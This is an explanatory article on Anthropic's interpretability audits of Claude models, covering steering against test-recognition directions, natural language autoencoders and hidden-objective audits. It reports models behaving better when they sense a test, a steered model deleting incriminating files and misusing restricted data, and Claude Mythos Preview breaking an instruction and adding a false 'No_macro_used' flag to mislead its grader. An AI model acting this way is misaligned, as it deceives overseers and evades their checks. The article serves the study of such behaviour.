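Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the new model, and $\alpha=-1$ gives the old one. When the researchers compared Sonnet 4.5 with its predecessor Sonnet 4 and raised $\alpha$ above zero, the model remarked on tests more frequently and often earlier in the response. In one scenario, the amplified model pointed out the set-up, although the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 did not.

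Something related to recognising tests probably grew during training, though perhaps not the ability itself. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising evaluations when asked, compared with earlier models. Anthropic therefore suspects that the model could already recognise evaluations near the start of post-training, and that later training made this recognition more prominent.

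The comparison also suggested a rival explanation for the good behaviour, which is that training may have weakened the model's bad characters. A latent for "mystical"-sounding, often harmful AI characters became less active, as did one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. No latent for deception or secrecy was among those that changed, but the researchers don't treat this as conclusive, and the dictionary might not have had a latent sensitive to either.

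### Turning the latents down

To test for an effect on behaviour, the researchers steered against 14 directions at every token. Ten were atoms. Four of these are described above, and the other six came from less systematic searches and had labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four directions were differences between the activation vectors for two short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as being tested and the second described it as having a conversation.

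| Test | Responses that mention a test, no steering | Misconduct, no steering | Misconduct, most effective direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8% to 9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, steering with any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but some directions produced no misconduct. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random latents from the same dictionary, with their atoms scaled to the same length. The random latents reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misconduct, so the misconduct wasn't just an effect of disturbing the model.

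With only ten random latents as controls, a single chosen latent that beats them all has a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09, by the formula given earlier for randomised models. The overall case is stronger than that because several directions raised the rate. But 8% to 9% is the highest of 14 results, all from the same 100 prompts, and would probably be lower on new prompts.

The control also covers only the atoms. The researchers scaled the four prompt-difference vectors by a constant and let their lengths vary, so those vectors had no matched null directions. The system card's most striking transcript comes from steering with one of them, the testing-versus-conversation vector. When the researchers turned it down, the model carried out its routine tasks and then deleted files that incriminated it, without the reasoning that usually accompanies misconduct in these scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges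 that the steering may have degraded the model's reasoning somewhat.

Longer audits gave similar results. An automated auditor ran 50 multi-turn scenarios with the model, and steering with the strongest directions raised the auditor's ratings of concerning behaviour well beyond the range for random latents. In one scenario, steering against "fake or suspicious content" led the model to train a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use", even though it wrote that doing so violated the policy. In general, the steered model went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing aims of its own.

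Sonnet 4 had misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. Steering with the most effective direction therefore undid roughly three quarters of the newer model's improvement on honeypots but less than a fifth of its improvement on sabotage, even though the newer model mentioned a test every time on the sabotage prompts. Either how often a model mentions a test is a poor guide to how much its good behaviour depends on recognising one, or the steering left much of that recognition in place.

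The second possibility complicates another of the card's results. The early version of the model was easier to push into misconduct than the final one, and in some cases it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that later training improved behaviour in ways unrelated to tests. That's plausible, but if the representation grew during training, subtracting a similar amount from both versions would leave more of it in the final one.

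### What else the directions might carry

The "fake or suspicious content" atom promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". In a honeypot about destroying evidence of improper payments, "fraud" can describe the wrongdoing in the scenario as well as the artificial set-up. Turning the direction down might make the model worse at detecting wrongdoing, so it would misbehave more even if it had never represented the scenario as a test.

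Anthropic discusses a version of this objection, in which the directions blend test recognition with ethical behaviour. It considers this unlikely because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the passages that activate the latents don't seem to be about ethics. The word "fraud" makes that less convincing for this latent. However, the model committed no financial crimes under any steering, which would be surprising if the steering had stopped it recognising fraud. A better test would be to steer the model while it handles requests to commit fraud that look like ordinary use. If misconduct rose as much there as on the honeypots, test recognition would be unlikely to explain the increase.

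The drop in remarks about tests is also ambiguous, because steering might remove the model's recognition of the test or only its tendency to comment on it. If steering removes only the comments, the model will keep behaving well because it still recognises the test, and an auditor will wrongly conclude that recognition makes no difference. Some of the directions that produced no misconduct may have removed only the comments.

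Another problem is that the honeypots closely resemble scenarios Anthropic had used in training, so the model may have learned to refuse in such scenarios. The latents for fake and machine-written text would then cue the trained refusal, whether or not the model infers that it is being evaluated. This would explain why the effect was largest on the honeypots, and it would make the result a poor guide to other tests.

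Steering also can't show that the latents matter without intervention. To study natural behaviour, the researchers sampled ten responses from the early version to each of the 100 honeypots. They used the early version because the final version mentioned the test in too many of its responses. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four latents predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly. Prediction was even weaker with activations from the prompts alone.

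Anthropic reads this as evidence that the latents explain a small part of the variation from trial to trial. But activations on a prompt are the same for all ten responses to it, so the prompt-only result can only reflect differences between prompts. The 100 prompts also differed in many other ways.

The weakest of the three claims is that recognising tests caused the model's good behaviour. The latents do represent artificial and fictional content, and they became more active. Steering against them also causes misconduct on some honeypots. But recognising tests explains at most part of the model's good behaviour, and there is no sign that it explains any of it on financial crimes.

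Results from Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, further weaken the causal claim. Anthropic had stopped training on honeypot-like prompts by then. Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but steering against similar directions had little effect on its rate of misconduct. Perhaps the link between these directions and misconduct was partly a product of how Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, although other parts of the training had also changed.

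The Sonnet audit also influenced how researchers chose their tools. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited it as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods, and argued for judging interpretability by its results on concrete safety tasks. The audit doesn't clearly show whether latents or prompt pairs work better, because their vectors had different lengths and one of each was among the strongest in the longer audits. But a prompt pair takes two sentences to write and needs no dictionary. In the Claude Opus 4.6 audit, described next, Anthropic built its test-recognition vectors from prompts.

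### Descriptions instead of a dictionary

In that audit, the researchers also used a new tool that turns an activation vector into a paragraph of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector $h$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average error

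$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. Before this, both models practise on summaries of text, because without that step the verbaliser writes nonsense. The summaries alone let the pair explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activation vectors, and full training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

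An NLA isn't limited to a fixed list of atoms, so it can express a concept that no SAE latent covers. Its output is also readable as written, so nobody has to infer a label from many passages, which Anthropic presents as its main advantage over SAEs. But like an SAE's, its loss rewards reconstruction rather than truth, so its two models could in principle develop a private code that only looks like English. This doesn't seem to have happened, because paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

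Invented details are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often right than specific ones, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more often right than isolated ones. They could check these claims against the text, but they had no such check for claims about what the model believes or intends, which auditors most want. An auditor who applies the same rules of thumb to those claims is assuming that they still hold.

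### Second evidence for a reading

The researchers treated an NLA's description as a hypothesis and looked for other evidence. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and descriptions of its activation vectors mentioned Russian even before the prompt reached the word "vodka", its most obvious Russian cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

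In another case, the second source of evidence was SAE latents. The researchers had deliberately set up a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

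They then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent contributes to a particular output. A latent for "ends in 91" was active from the original problem onwards and outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. This supports the account of where the answer came from but doesn't test the claim about deception.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, examined a more worrying case, in which the model used a macro in a script despite instructions not to and added a variable called `No_macro_used`, set to true. The NLA's output described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader. The script proves that the variable was false, but the NLA's description is the only evidence of the motive.

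Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar reading on Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number while the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's descriptions at one token of the system prompt and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when a random vector was added. So the descriptions had captured something the model was using in that toy setting. This makes the reading of the Mythos transcript more credible, although that transcript involves a different model and task.

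### Does an NLA detect silent recognition?

The researchers then returned to the problem from the Sonnet audit. They sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a grader read the NLA's description of each token. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

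As a baseline, the same procedure flagged two of 50 transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. Two in 50 is 4%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that barely clears 5% may be no different from ordinary use. The any-of-50 rule also magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged a fraction $q$ of descriptions, independently of one another, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

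$$1-(1-q)^{50}$$

which is 5% for $q=0.001$ and 39% for $q=0.01$. The rule can also miss things. On the blackmail test, the model said it was in a test more often than the NLA measure detected it, apparently because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand rarely landed near the remark.

Comparing an evaluation with an altered version of itself avoids some of these difficulties, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in two ways. Steering the model towards test recognition raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. This shows that the NLA can read the steering direction, but the effect is partly a product of the method, because they added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads.

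They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were within the noise. One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a lab, but a measure that only detected exam formats would also fall after that change. One description that the grader accepted as test-aware refers to a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known science benchmark). A model can recognise the style of a benchmark without believing that anyone is evaluating it, much as a latent can respond to talk about deception when nobody is deceiving.

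The researchers say that the measure is good only for comparisons, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test. Together, the checks make it likely that the NLA detects something related to test recognition that the model doesn't state. They don't show that what the NLA detects affects the model's behaviour.

### NLAs and SAEs on the same audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the two tools directly on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted hidden objective. That model's training included documents about a made-up Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if it discovered the model had learned that its odd habits exploited these biases.

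An NLA and the ability to chat could be enough, but SAEs did not reliably help in any combination of tools. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA was good at revealing the connecting idea but didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

The comparison favoured the NLA in one respect. The researchers trained both tools on general text without the Oxford documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model and so already contained what the model had learned from those documents. The SAE started without that knowledge, and in earlier work agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents. Starting from a copy is legitimate, since an auditor of a real model could do the same, but it leaves open whether the NLA was reading the activation vectors or just tended to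 mention reward-model bias. Running it on activation vectors from the original Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two.

The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model described specific biases but never mentioned reward models. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which included the Oxford documents, it did well by searching, and the NLA did not improve its results.

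### Practice in December 2026

The Anthropic team's turn towards investigating unwanted behaviour is part of a wider change in its research priorities. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey said that over the previous year it had moved to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

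A model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence for auditors. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, auditors will have to rely more on activations, and misreading them will do more harm.

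The audits no longer rely mainly on dictionaries. Besides NLAs, the team uses the Jacobian lens, which applies a linear map to the activation vector at a middle layer to read out the concepts represented there. The map is computed by averaging Jacobians, matrices that describe how small changes in one layer affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting activation vectors into clusters, fitting a separate map to each cluster and giving little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. Others at Anthropic work with the model's own neurons, as Shone and Dunlap do.

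Work on SAEs continues on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presented turn-averaged SAEs, which work with averages over a whole turn of conversation. That might suit concepts like deception, which often depend on more than a few words. In the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic used SAE latents mostly to check hypotheses from an NLA, either through attribution graphs or by testing whether the active latents fitted the NLA's description. The two methods generally agreed, but both learn by reconstructing activation vectors, so they could share some errors.
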